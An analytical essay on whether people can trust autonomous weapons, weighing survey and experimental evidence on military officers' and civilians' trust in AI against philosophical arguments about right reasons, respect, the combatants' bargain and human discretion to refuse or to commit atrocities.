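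The criticisms of the sample are sound, but the strike figures don't refute the survey. A controller under fire uses whatever is available and suits the target, and may still wish there were someone in the cockpit. Much of the fighting Anderson and colleagues describe took place after the survey closed. On availability, they reply that drone strikes kept increasing even as more fighter jets arrived, which suggests that controllers weren't merely putting up with drones. In *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018), Paul Scharre of CNAS, a Washington think tank, predicted that troops would learn to trust drones. Perhaps the troops of 2014 did have doubts and lost many of them as the drones performed well. If so, a track record can overcome doubts about a pilot's motives.

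The aircraft are also dated. The Hoover Institution, where Schneider now works, says cheap quadcopters matter more on today's battlefields than expensive aircraft flown from across the globe.

### What officers want from a military AI

A later survey did cover machines that act without a human. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, of the US Army War College, surveyed senior officers there and at the Naval War College. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* (which shares its title with Roff and Danks's article) describes the method. Nearly a hundred officers each read nine short scenarios about a war in which American forces use a new AI technology. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the scenarios, including how precise the technology was, whether a human supervised it, how many civilians died and who regulated it. The officers then rated their trust from "strongly distrust" to "strongly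 trust". Because the features varied independently, he could estimate how much each one affected trust.

The officers' trust fell sharply when the machine used lethal force autonomously, which agrees with what Galliott and Wyatt found among Australian cadets. The officers' trust rose when the machine was precise, had human supervision, protected friendly troops and civilians, and helped the mission succeed. International oversight also raised it, even when the officers read that China or Russia was adopting similar weapons. In November Lushenko gave the survey to nearly five hundred American officer cadets, who trusted the machines more than the senior officers did and would accept more misidentified targets if the mission benefited.

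Lushenko concludes that moral considerations matter a great deal to officers. That seems right, but these considerations concern what the machine does and who oversees it. One officer, for example, wanted to know the ratio of civilians killed to American soldiers saved. Officers could not indicate whether the machine's reasons mattered to them, because those reasons were not among the nine features. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, also defines trust as a decision to use a technology in the expectation that it will perform reliably, and distinguishes this from a judgement that its conduct is rightful. An experiment using that definition is likely to find process-based trust. The definition may well be the right one for buying equipment, but it can't show that officers would be indifferent to a machine's reasons if they knew them.

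Lushenko makes clear that the senior officers are not a representative sample of the armed forces, but he cites research in which senior British officers relied on largely the same considerations when they judged military AI.

### An adviser's decision and its reasons

Two experiments from 2026 varied whether an AI's reasons appealed to people, or whether it gave any reasons at all. In the first, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people in Britain and the United States filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then read eight everyday dilemmas with advice from three chatbots, and chose which chatbot they would want to ask about a similar decision.

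One dilemma was whether to go to a friend's birthday party or stay at home to prepare a presentation. If the questionnaire indicated that a participant cared more about kindness than achievement, the researchers inferred that her values favoured the party. One chatbot agreed with both her decision and her reasons, telling her to go because being there would show that she cared about her friend, Maya. A second agreed only with her decision, telling her to go because it would help her reputation. The third agreed only with her reasons, telling her to stay at home because caring for Maya also meant not wearing herself out.

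Participants chose the chatbot that shared only their reasons 40 per cent of the time, the one that shared both their reasons and their decision 31 per cent, and the one that shared only their decision 29 per cent. The first chatbot's lead does not establish that participants preferred shared reasons. Comparing the last two chatbots isolates the effect of reasons, because both recommended the decision that the participant's values favoured and differed only in the reasons they gave. The gap between them was 1.9 percentage points, well within the range of chance.

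Park and colleagues suggest that people may like an adviser who starts from their values and offers a different conclusion. Another explanation is possible because, as the researchers acknowledge, the questionnaire measured general values and not what people wanted to do in each case. A kind person may badly want to stay at home and work, and an adviser who tells her that a good friend could do so may be giving her permission more than a new perspective.

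The researchers then asked which chatbot, if any, participants would use for new tasks, such as answering a hostile comment or screening job candidates. Participants would not consult any of them in 12 per cent of cases, and would not let any of them act on their behalf in 38 per cent. The figure for drafting a message that participants could edit first was 27 per cent, though the situations there were different. Participants refused to let a chatbot act about as often on tasks that affected other people (40 per cent) as on personal ones (37 per cent). Those who would let one act split almost equally among the three chatbots.

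This last result is the most relevant to delegation, and it gives no sign that people are more willing to let an AI act when it shares their reasons. The result is imprecise, since only 93 people would let any of the chatbots act, and it is compatible with a difference of more than ten points in either direction. Participants also had to guess how each chatbot would handle the new task, and they knew their choices would have no real consequences.

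In the second experiment, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (*A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, 2026) measured influence instead of preference. In a study run by the Russian bank Sberbank's neuroscience laboratory in Moscow, 165 people answered eighteen moral dilemmas like the trolley problem. A control group answered alone. Each member of a second group joined a video call with six actors who posed as participants and all gave the same answer. The other two groups heard recordings in a synthetic voice that they believed was an AI. One of these groups heard only the AI's answer, while the other also heard a sentence or two of justification, for instance that one option would save more lives. In twelve of the dilemmas, the actors or the AI gave answers that went against what most of the control group thought right.

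The researchers scored how far each person's answers were from those expected of someone who conformed, so a lower score meant more influence. The average was 1.12 with the human majority, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave only answers. The difference between the two AI groups was large. The difference between the AI that gave reasons and the human majority was small enough to be due to chance, but with groups of about forty people, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

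People seem to have gone along with the humans and the AI in different ways. They answered both aloud and on a private form. In the human group, 56 per cent of the spoken answers differed from the private ones, which suggests that many people were only avoiding an argument. With the AI that gave reasons, 2.6 per cent differed. In interviews afterwards, some people who had heard the AI's reasons described it as rational and well informed about ethics, while some who had heard only its answers thought it badly trained. One called it "a soulless machine". Venerina and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which people followed moral advice from ChatGPT and underestimated how much it had influenced them.

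The experiment shows that giving reasons makes an AI more influential, but it doesn't show that people trusted the AI because of its reasons. If someone gives me a good argument, I can accept it without trusting them, because I can check it myself. The AI's justifications may have worked the same way. The experiment also had no group in which humans gave reasons, so it can't show whether reasons matter more from a person than from a machine. And since the reasons were scripted, people were influenced by reasons that no machine had acted on.

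Neither experiment involved real lethal decisions. Park and colleagues asked about parties and jobs, and the deaths in the Moscow dilemmas were imaginary. Experiments on whether people accept an AI's advice about targets come closer to war, but a human still makes the final choice. A person taking advice can reject a bad argument before anything happens, but the farmer by the road and the commander who has lost contact with the munition cannot. An explanation that arrives after the attack can give them a reason for trust only if earlier explanations have been a good guide to what the weapon does next.

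## Whether killing must be done for the right reasons

The people in those experiments mostly wanted a military machine to be accurate and to have a human in charge of it. Some philosophers think that killing by even a perfectly accurate machine would be morally wrong in some way, because a decision to kill should come from someone who understands what killing is and acts on that understanding. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) made a well-known case for this view in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. They raise two objections to autonomous weapons, only one of which depends on the machine making mistakes.

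### Judgement and lists of rules

That objection starts from the claim that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules. Philosophers with otherwise different views tend to accept this. A follower of Kant needs judgement to see which principle a situation falls under, and someone who favours the rules with the best results needs it to tell whether a rule applies. Purves and colleagues reason that if machines can only follow rules, they can't reproduce moral judgement and will eventually make wrong decisions.

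Purves and colleagues are concerned with errors of moral judgment, as distinct from errors of fact or execution. A soldier may mistake a camera for a gun, or aim at a fighter and, because he is exhausted, hit the farmer next to him. He makes a moral error if he knows all the facts and shoots straight, but wrongly thinks that destroying one truck is worth the lives of the family asleep beside it. Purves and colleagues expect machines to make fewer errors of the first two kinds than soldiers do, but good sensors and quick reactions don't improve moral judgment.

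The objection that rules can't capture morality is weaker against machines that learn. Philosophers who make it usually mean that nobody could write down a usable set of principles that gives the right answer in every case. Nobody can write down such principles for recognising a face either, yet machines trained on examples recognise faces. A trained system follows a procedure, but it needn't be one that anybody could state as a list.

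Sparrow's *Robots and respect* makes the deeper objection that a set of rules might separate murder from other killings but wouldn't capture why murder is a great evil, which depends on its place among many other moral and emotional responses. *Why machines cannot be moral* similarly concludes that engineers could build at best a "shallow simulacrum of ethics". That may be true, but a machine that doesn't understand why murder is evil might still sort killings correctly, so the objection doesn't settle whether it would shoot the wrong people.

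If machines do lack judgement, that counts directly against trusting them. Sparrow argues that designing the weapon to consult a human about hard cases wouldn't help, because noticing that a case is hard takes the same judgement as deciding it. Sparrow accepts that the problem matters less in submarine warfare or air combat, where machines may reliably tell military targets from civilian ones.

### A machine that never errs

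The other objection grants the machine a perfect record. Its steps are roughly these.

1. Acting for a reason takes certain states of mind, such as a belief and a desire, or at least an attitude of treating something as a reason.
2. Machines have no such states, so they can't act for reasons.
3. Whoever decides whom to kill in war should decide for the right reasons.
4. So a machine that always chose the right target would still fall short of what the decision requires.
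5. So there is a serious moral reason not to let machines decide whom to kill.

Purves and colleagues allow that something else could outweigh this reason, for instance if machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

Language-model agents have made step 2 less obvious than it was in 2015, but the argument mainly depends on step 3. Purves and colleagues support that step by imagining two soldiers. One hates an ethnic group and wants to kill its members. When his country goes to war with them for a just cause, he enlists, fires only on enemy fighters and never breaks a rule. The other is a sociopath who follows the rules just as strictly but feels nothing about the people he kills. They expect us to be uneasy about sending either man to war, and they think a machine is like the sociopath. They acknowledge that armies already contain some sociopaths, but they distinguish failing to screen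 out a few from sending large numbers of them as a policy.

The unease may have more than one source. In real life, a man who wants these people dead might stop checking whether they are fighters once nobody is watching. The example rules this out, but it is hard to stop worrying about it, so some of what looks like disapproval of his motive may be distrust. The sociopath also disappoints us in a way that a machine can't, because people ought to care about one another.

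A soldier who enlisted for the wages raises a different difficulty, because few people think his lawful shots are wrong. One could reply that the wages explain why he is in the army but not why he fires at this man rather than at the farmer. When he shoots a man burying a mine, his reason may be that the mine would blow up a convoy. This reply keeps step 3 from implying that most professional armies kill wrongly, but only by limiting it to the soldier's reasons for choosing the target. The soldier who hates the enemy can also fire at this man because he is burying a mine, even if hatred makes him glad to do it.

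Suppose a soldier hates the man he is about to shoot and will enjoy killing him. He is the only soldier who can see the man, and unless he shoots, a convoy two minutes away will drive onto a mine. He seems right to shoot, although his pleasure in it reflects badly on him. If his hatred made the shot wrong, his commander should tell him to hold his fire and let the convoy hit the mine, which is hard to believe.

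Intentions sometimes affect whether an attack is wrong. Just-war thinkers have cared about them since Augustine, and many philosophers distinguish a pilot who bombs a weapons factory, knowing that some civilians will die, from one who bombs civilians to spread terror. These pilots have different plans, since the one who wants to spread terror would go after the civilians if they left town. A hateful soldier who follows the law as strictly as his comrades has the same plan as they do. Bad motives therefore seem to make a killing wrong mainly when they change what the killer sets out to do.

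James Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, calls the argument of Purves and colleagues unsound. (He is not Thomas Simpson, who doubts that robots can win over villagers.) Even if the argument is sound, it gives no reason to expect worse conduct from the machine, because it assumes that the machine always chooses correctly. It would show that people shouldn't hand over certain decisions even to an agent that reliably gets them right.

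Motives matter to trust mostly as evidence of what someone will do next. If a hateful soldier obeys the law only because he fears a court-martial, his commander has good reason not to send him out alone.

### Self-driving cars and cleverer mines

Purves and colleagues worry that any argument against autonomous weapons may also count against machines that most people welcome. A self-driving car whose brakes fail might have to hit either a cyclist or a wall, and, like a loitering munition, it would not choose for the right reasons. They answer that the advantages of such cars could outweigh the objection, since a car that never gets tired and reacts almost instantly should have fewer accidents than a human driver.

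This answer defends the cars against the objection, but a supporter of autonomous weapons can use it too, because the objection would also be outweighed if a weapon saved enough farmers. Somebody intends the weapon's target to die, whereas nobody intends the car to hit anyone, but this difference doesn't seem to support the objection, since the intention belongs to the people who sent the weapon, and they can act for reasons.

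Landmines raise a similar problem. An ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it, without choosing anyone. A mine that could tell soldiers from civilians would choose its victims, but not for the right reasons, so Purves and colleagues concede that their objection applies to this mine and not to the ordinary one. They add that the new mine might still be better overall because it would spare civilians. Even so, one might question why sparing civilians should count against a mine at all.

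### A bargain between soldiers

Two of the three philosophers later tried an argument that doesn't depend on soldiers' motives. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins (2020) observe that the earlier objection "cuts both ways", because a machine that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, anyone worried about motives should welcome replacing them with machines.

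The new argument starts from the question of why soldiers may kill one another at all. Normally everyone has a right not to be attacked. According to the doctrine of the moral equality of combatants, soldiers on both sides of a war may attack each other within the rules, whichever side has the better cause. Skerker and colleagues explain this as an exchange in which each soldier gives up her right not to be targeted by enemy soldiers and gets permission to target them. She doesn't give up her right to life altogether, because then anyone would be allowed to kill her. An enemy who kills her wantonly or cruelly still wrongs her.

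She can make this exchange only with someone capable of having duties, which takes a certain moral maturity. A boy who doesn't hit his brother because he fears punishment is obedient but not yet mature. Maturity includes appreciating how much a life matters to the person living it. Skerker and colleagues think people learn this from having projects that can fail and from knowing they will die. A machine could follow the laws of war perfectly without any of this. They consider such a machine worse placed than a sociopath, who at least values his own life.

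So soldiers have not given machines permission to attack them, and a commander can't transfer her own permission to a machine. Skerker and colleagues compare her to an accountant, whose permission to read a client's financial papers doesn't allow him to send them to another firm. An officer who deploys an autonomous weapon similarly breaks the bargain, and wrongs the soldiers it kills even if all of them are fighters.

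For Skerker and colleagues, a soldier who hates his enemies is still covered by the bargain because he can act for moral reasons, whether or not he does. Children and trained dogs are not covered, and an army of either would wrong the people it attacked. Wood compares autonomous weapons with combat dogs to show how soldiers could trust such weapons, but on this view the comparison would be a reason not to use them.

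An obvious objection is that few soldiers agreed to anything of the kind. Skerker and colleagues accept that soldiers don't expressly consent, but argue that volunteers take on a role and can be modeled as accepting the rules that go with it. They leave conscripts aside, a large omission because conscripts do much of the fighting in many wars. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow rejects a similar appeal to consent by supporters of drones, who cite reports that some civilians prefer drone strikes to their own army's more destructive operations. Sparrow replies that this consent is in effect coerced, because the alternative is a worse threat. Conscripts who will be jailed if they refuse to fight are not much freer to consent.

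If the consent is only hypothetical, it also matters what sensible soldiers would agree to. If a machine recognised surrender better than frightened young soldiers do, a soldier who wanted to live might well prefer an agreement that let both sides use it. Skerker and colleagues would answer that nobody can waive a right in favour of a machine, because machines have no duties. But the soldier could give the enemy commander permission to use the machine, much as a patient lets a surgeon use a device that makes some of the cuts itself.

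A shell doesn't grasp the value of life either, yet soldiers fire shells at each other without breaking any bargain. Skerker and colleagues reply that the soldier who fires a gun does the targeting himself. Even a missile officer on a submarine, who never sees the people he kills, can grapple with what he is doing. An autonomous weapon targets people on its own. But they grant that people who use an unsophisticated weapon do the killing themselves. The munition over the road, with its camera, classifier and threshold, may well be that unsophisticated, in which case their argument doesn't apply to it. It would apply to a machine that followed the laws of war as well as a soldier does but didn't understand them. Improving a permissible weapon could therefore make it impermissible.

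Skerker and colleagues also consider the reply that a machine able to follow the laws of war that well would have to understand the value of life, and so would qualify for the bargain. They deny this, because a machine that weighs lives worse than soldiers do might still break the rules no more often, by seeing better and reacting faster. This seems right, and it is a reason to be careful with test records, since a machine that does well in trials that depend on perception may do badly where the hard part is weighing lives.

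They offer all this mainly to explain why so many people recoil from such weapons, not to prove that the weapons are always wrong. One of the three admits to not finding death by robot any worse than death by terrorist. People who reason from individual rights also reach different verdicts. Simpson and Müller start from the rights-based structure of just-war theory, without adding up the lives saved, and conclude that using killer robots can be permissible.

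If the bargain argument works, it shows that the machine lacks permission, which is different from being untrustworthy. Patients may be right to trust the best surgeon in a city even if she has no licence to operate. Skerker and colleagues do say that people need moral maturity before others can trust them with such permissions. But they require only the capacity to respond to moral reasons, which an enemy may have and never use. A soldier deciding whether to surrender needs to know whether the enemy outside her dugout will actually hold his fire.

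### Respect and the commander's part

Sparrow's own argument in *Robots and respect* is about the relationship between the killer and the person killed. He draws on Thomas Nagel's 1972 essay "War and Massacre", in which Nagel argues that even in war we must treat the people we attack as persons, in a way they could recognise. A soldier who fires at an enemy because the man is fighting, and stops when the man surrenders, is responding to what his enemy does. Sparrow suggests that this relationship seems to be missing when a robot picks the target, because in a sense nobody decides whether that person should live or die.

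Sparrow concedes that this treats the robot as the killer. Unless the robot is a moral agent, it could equally be described as the means by which the commander kills, and the relationship is then between the commander and the person killed. The commander may not know who that person is, but neither does an officer who launches a cruise missile at a point a thousand kilometres away. If that officer can still respect the people the missile kills, it is hard to see why the robot's commander could not. Sparrow notes that the comparison might make people more uncomfortable about missiles. And the more a weapon's supporters praise its ability to make complex decisions by itself, the less convincing it is to describe it as simply carrying out its commander's intentions.

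Sparrow's fallback argument applies even if the commander counts as the killer. Mutilating a corpse causes no pain, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt for the dead person. What counts as mutilation depends partly on what a society considers disrespectful. Sparrow thinks most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone treats that person like vermin, and that this shared understanding is enough to justify a ban.

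Sparrow admits that resting the case on convention makes it weaker than opponents of these weapons might like. The evidence of a shared understanding is also thin. In the survey Sparrow cites, 55 per cent of respondents opposed such weapons, but nobody asked them why, and some may have doubted that the weapons would work. Conventions can also be bad. If soldiers felt disgraced by being killed by women, their enemy would have little reason to send only men.

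A soldier could be sure that a robot would spare him if he surrendered and still find it insulting to be hunted by one. The argument from respect, if sound, shows that being hunted by a robot is insulting, but not how dangerous it is. Disrespect can indirectly increase the danger, though, because an army that thinks of its enemies as vermin may not bother to build weapons that let them surrender.

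### Whose reasons count

Suppose a commander learns that fighters are mining a road that ambulances use. She finds out when the farmers go home, waits until they are indoors, and sends a munition to attack anyone laying mines there before dawn. It kills one man, who was laying a mine. If the munition is her weapon and she is the killer, she killed him for good reasons, and step 3 of the argument from right reasons gives no reason to object.

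Wood claims that machines execute processes and do not act. If so, asking whether the munition acted for the right reasons makes no more sense than asking whether a rifle bolt did. The people who built and launched the munition acted, so their reasons are the ones to examine. Wood's claim would also undermine the bargain argument, since a commander can use something that never acts but can't hand a task over to it.

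This is a good answer for a simple weapon, but the commander's reasons may justify the launch without anyone having judged the killing itself. She had reasons for attacking mine-layers on that road that night, but none that concerned this particular man, because she had never seen him. If he was a fifteen-year-old whom the fighters had forced to dig, nobody considered that before he died.

She would leave a similar gap if she sent a patrol, because she wouldn't see the man then either, but the soldiers would add their own reasons to hers. MacIntosh (2017) regards deploying a robot as deputising an agent one doesn't directly control, much like deploying a soldier. But a soldier can look at the boy and refuse to fire, whereas only the process fills the gap when she uses the munition.

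Some of the missing reasons might come from the designers. Skerker and colleagues discuss the philosopher Michael Robillard, who argues that an autonomous weapon makes no real decisions and only carries out conditional orders that people programmed earlier, so its designers are responsible for the deaths. Skerker and colleagues object that soldiers have no bargain with designers. If they did, an enemy could shoot a retired engineer because she helped to design an aircraft thirty years ago. Their reply is fair as a point about who is a legitimate target, but the designers still influenced who died. They may have had good reasons for all their choices, but they made them without seeing the man who was killed.

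Supporters of autonomous weapons sometimes treat this distance as an advantage. The Blog of the APA's *The moral case for the development of autonomous weapon systems* (2022) argues that states are obliged to deploy sophisticated ones because these weapons spare the states' own troops moral and psychological risk as well as the risk of death. A soldier who doesn't have to decide whether to kill the man by the road can't make the wrong decision. But if the commander's reasons are the ones that count, much of the moral risk passes to her, and she has to take it without seeing the man.

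People who depend on the munition therefore have to trust both the commander's reasons and the weapon's process, and neither can substitute for the other. Her concern for farmers doesn't make the classifier more accurate, but it should make her find out how accurate it is. If she launches without asking how often it mistakes a farmer clearing a drain for a mine-layer, the farmers have little reason to trust her, even if she sincerely wishes them well.

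## Human discretion to refuse, to spare and to commit atrocities

A soldier who sees that the figure digging in the road is a frightened boy of fifteen may decide not to shoot, even if her orders and the law allow her to. The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, argues that this freedom is worth keeping. Once an autonomous weapon has picked a target, it will carry out its programming, whereas a person can still refuse. Leveringhaus concludes that removing people from the point of attack makes it impossible to revise the decision to kill. Unlike the argument from right reasons, this one is partly about who survives, because if soldiers sometimes hold their fire and machines never do, soldiers will spare some people whom machines would have killed.

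### Sparing a lawful target

Enemy fighters have no right to be left alone during combat, but Leveringhaus argues that killing one can still be regrettable because rights aren't the only moral consideration. Many fighters have done nothing in particular and die because they were in the wrong place. Pity can be a good reason to spare someone whom it would be permissible to kill.

In a well-known case from Anzio, Italy, during the Second World War, British soldiers spotted a German who was enjoying the spring weather and hadn't noticed he was exposed. They discussed whether to shoot him and decided to scare him away instead. Their sergeant thought they should have killed him, because he could now tell his friends exactly where the British trenches were. The political theorist Michael Walzer treats the soldiers' decision as an example of compassion. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller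 (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, has more sympathy with the sergeant. He points out that the German may have gone on to kill prisoners, and that if enough soldiers spared their enemies, their side would lose the war, which would be bad if it was resisting aggression.

Heller also thinks such mercy is too rare to matter much, and cites a figure that about 90 per cent of soldiers in Vietnam shot at the enemy in combat. But a soldier who fires in nearly every battle may still let one man go, so the figure doesn't show how often soldiers spare people. Heller is right that mercy can do harm. Leveringhaus accepts this too, and says in earlier work, quoted by Heller, that pity would be out of place towards a militia about to commit a massacre. The soldiers at Anzio could at least consider what harm might come from sparing that particular man.

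Distance is a more serious difficulty, because a bomber crew at 15,000 feet never sees the people below and can hardly take pity on them. Leveringhaus replies that someone in the crew still has to press the button, but he also accepts that many existing weapons may be more troubling than people assume. Because nobody owes an enemy fighter mercy, he allows that other benefits could outweigh the loss of mercy, and that armies could be justified in using autonomous weapons if they saved enough lives. Under his argument, supporters of these weapons only have to show that the gain is large.

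### A refusal at My Lai

Refusing to take part in a crime is another use of the same freedom, and probably a more important one. On March 16, 1968, Hugh Thompson was flying a light observation helicopter near the Vietnamese village of My Lai while American troops swept the area below, according to HistoryNet. Nobody fired at him. When he realised the troops were slaughtering civilians, he blocked them with his helicopter, had his crew train their machine guns on them, and rescued a group of villagers from a bunker. He landed again beside a ditch full of bodies, and his crew chief, Glenn Andreotta, waded in and brought out a living boy. Thompson then reported the massacre to his officers, which led to an order to cease fire (Americans Who Tell the Truth's *Hugh Thompson*). Fellow officers shunned him for years.

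A machine with a firm rule against attacking civilians would not have killed the villagers, but it would not have rescued them either unless somebody had foreseen the need. Thompson's job that day was to observe, but he saw that his own side's actions gave him a reason to intervene. This kind of responsiveness to reasons makes a comrade trustworthy in situations nobody has planned for.

But the men he stopped were also human, and they kept shooting when they could have lowered their rifles. My Lai therefore supports Leveringhaus only in part, since human discretion also allowed the massacre that he limited.

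### What soldiers in Iraq admitted

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks that soldiers' discretion leads to more deaths than it prevents. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013) and other work, he argues that robots could eventually treat civilians better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait when a target is uncertain, even at the risk of being destroyed. It can also have better sensors than human eyes and ears, and it can operate without fear or anger, as other supporters of these weapons also say. Arkin nevertheless writes in IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Robotic Weapons Could Reduce Civilian Casualties* that he is not averse to a ban but considers one premature.

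Arkin's evidence about soldiers includes a US Army mental health survey in Iraq. In late summer and autumn 2006, an Army team gave anonymous questionnaires to 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, and for the first time asked about ethics. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) reports the soldiers' answers. Thirty-seven per cent said they had insulted or cursed at civilians to their faces, 13 per cent had damaged property unnecessarily, and 6 per cent had hit or kicked a civilian unnecessarily. A larger survey in 2007 produced almost the same results.

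Forty-one per cent of soldiers and 44 per cent of Marines thought torture should be allowed if it would save a comrade's life, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*. Many would not have reported a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian. Time reports that 55 per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of Marines would have reported one, but Warner and colleagues put the figure for soldiers at 44 per cent.

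These figures don't describe the whole army because officials chose the units that had seen the most combat, according to an Associated Press report in the Sun Journal. The published questions also covered insults, blows and property damage, so the survey doesn't measure how often soldiers unlawfully killed anyone. But it shows that many soldiers in hard fighting mistreated civilians, and that many lacked Thompson's willingness to report his own side.

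Schieman (2024), who teaches at West Point, replies in *LAWS and the Law* that soldiers who break the law nearly always understand what it requires, while machines so far generally do not. He considers this understanding morally important even in soldiers who make poor use of it. It does not help a civilian whom a soldier is kicking, but it may make soldiers easier to improve, because an officer can appeal to what they already know.

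There is some evidence that training can reduce misconduct by soldiers. From December 2007, commanders in one division in Iraq discussed clips from war films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* with their troops. Warner and colleagues surveyed 397 soldiers from one brigade before this training and 421 about three months after it. The share who admitted damaging property unnecessarily fell from 13.6 to 5.0 per cent, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a civilian rose from 36 to 59 per cent. The study had no comparison brigade without the training. Since the amount of combat was the best predictor of misconduct, a quieter few months could explain part of the improvement. Soldiers who had taken part in the discussions may also have been less willing to admit misconduct.

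### Should anyone reconsider at the last moment?

The law professor Mary Ellen O'Connell argues that a human should decide just before a weapon kills, because that is the last chance to reconsider. MacIntosh (2021), in *Fire and Forget*, compares this to the last telephone call to a governor who might stay an execution. He replies that the result matters more than who decides, and argues that anyone would choose a good robot that would spare someone who does not deserve to die over a bad human who would kill them. He therefore asks for "meaningful moral control" instead of meaningful human control, meaning that the right thing happens, whoever or whatever brings it about.

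He then describes cases in which reconsidering would make things worse. A commander may be best informed and think most clearly when she launches the weapon, and expect to be confused or tempted later. If she has already accounted for the compassion she will feel, it shouldn't change her mind just before impact. In another case, several operators each send a recallable drone at the same target. Each might recall his drone on learning that it was likely to be the one that killed, and the target would survive even though everyone agreed that it had to be destroyed. An enemy can also use the radio link that allows a recall to hack the weapon.

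MacIntosh accepts some second thoughts, and thinks a commander should reconsider if she learns that far more people will die than she expected. By that standard, the boy's age is a good reason to reconsider, because the commander who launched the munition over the road didn't know it. MacIntosh would be content to let a robot reconsider if it could detect such changes, but this munition can't, and it has lost its radio link.

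MacIntosh also considers the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's view that someone who is about to kill, and finds they can't, may learn something about justice or mercy. He replies that people can often learn the same lesson afterwards by visiting the scene or talking to witnesses and relatives. A lesson learned that way may help the next boy, but only after this one has been killed.

"Meaningful moral control" sensibly describes what everyone wants, but not how a commander can get it. In MacIntosh's example we already know that the robot is good and the human is bad, whereas an army has to work this out from test results and service records. MacIntosh also assumes that the planner is rational and has morally acceptable goals, which makes it much easier to do without a check on the planner.

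### The tired recruit

Heller argues that critics of autonomous weapons make a similar assumption about soldiers. They compare machines with an imaginary person who sees accurately, thinks rationally, controls his anger and fear, and does what he has decided to do. In one of their examples, a soldier comes across children playing with toy guns, recognises the fear in their mother's face and understands that it is a game. In Heller's version, the soldier is a new recruit who hasn't slept for thirty-six hours, has recently seen a close friend die, and is terrified of dying. There is fighting all around him and the boys are fifteen. He may mistake fear for anger or a toy for a weapon, or pull the trigger by reflex.

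Heller supports this with a large body of psychological research. In one experiment, people holding a gun were more likely to think that others were holding guns too. In another, American cadets had to decide quickly whether men in photographs were armed, and they mistook tools for weapons more often after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing. When Army Rangers and Navy SEALs went through simulated combat with little sleep and constant pressure, their mental performance fell by more than it does in people who are drunk. In a shooting test, anxious police officers fired at nearly one in five surrendering suspects.

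Soldiers sometimes mistake civilians for enemies because of what they expect to see. In 2021 an American drone strike in Afghanistan killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military had been expecting a suicide attack from a car of the same make and model as the one it struck, and the general who investigated blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs. Compassion could hardly have prevented the strike, because the crew thought they were attacking a bomber. Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused 50 per cent of those in Afghanistan.

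Most of these studies concern soldiers who misjudge what they see, but a study of Norwegian cadets is more directly relevant to refusal. After severe sleep deprivation, 59 per cent of the cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants. Exhaustion makes soldiers shoot the wrong people, and it may also make them worse at refusing orders to do so.

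Heller doubts that training can help much, since attempts to rid people of such biases have mostly failed and experienced naval officers in one simulation were as biased as trainees. The results from the brigade in Iraq suggest that this is too pessimistic about training's effect on deliberate misconduct, though they provide little evidence about split-second errors. Heller's evidence shows only that soldiers fall short of an ideal. Only tests of machines can show whether they do better, and Heller's claim that they eventually will is a forecast.

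Atrocities don't always come from panic or rage. *Crimes of Dispassion* places autonomous weapons in a long history of systematic killing that it accuses supporters of neglecting. This is a useful corrective to Arkin, because a government planning a massacre may need calm people who follow instructions. Eliminating anger would do nothing to prevent that kind of killing, which could become easier if those carrying it out were unable to refuse.

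### When discretion saves lives

A calculation with invented numbers can show how refusals and atrocities trade off. Suppose that a share *w* of an army's orders are wrongful, such as orders to attack a village as punishment. Soldiers refuse a wrongful order with probability *r*, but they also turn a rightful mission into a wrongful killing with probability *a*, out of fear, anger or revenge. Suppose also that a machine obeys every order, which is a harsh assumption, and adds no errors of its own, which is a generous one.

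With machines, the share of missions that end in a wrongful killing is simply *w*. With soldiers, it is *w*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *w*)*a*, which counts the wrongful orders they obey and the rightful missions they spoil. Soldiers therefore do better when

*w* × *r* > (1 − *w*) × *a*.

The left side is the wrongful killings that soldiers prevent by refusing, and the right side is the wrongful killings they add. The condition holds when *w* is greater than *a* / (*a* + *r*). If soldiers refuse 30 per cent of wrongful orders and spoil 1 per cent of rightful missions, the break-even value of *w* is 0.01 / 0.31, or about 3.2 per cent.

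| Share of orders that are wrongful | Wrongful killings per 1,000 missions, machines | Wrongful killings per 1,000 missions, soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 16.9 |
| 3.2% | 32 | 32 |
| 10% | 100 | 79 |

The break-even point rises to about 9 per cent if soldiers refuse only one wrongful order in ten, and falls to about 0.3 per cent if they spoil only one rightful mission in a thousand. Training that reduces misconduct without making soldiers more obedient would therefore strengthen the case for keeping them.

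Nobody knows the value of *r*, but a poll suggests how soldiers expect to behave. In June 2025, researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst asked 818 active-duty American troops about unlawful orders. Only 9 per cent said they would obey any order, according to Air Force Times' *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (2025). Yet 69 per cent of those asked first about an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city said they would obey it, compared with 56 per cent of those who had first answered questions about the duty to disobey. Between a third and a half said they would refuse specific orders, such as to shoot civilians or torture prisoners.

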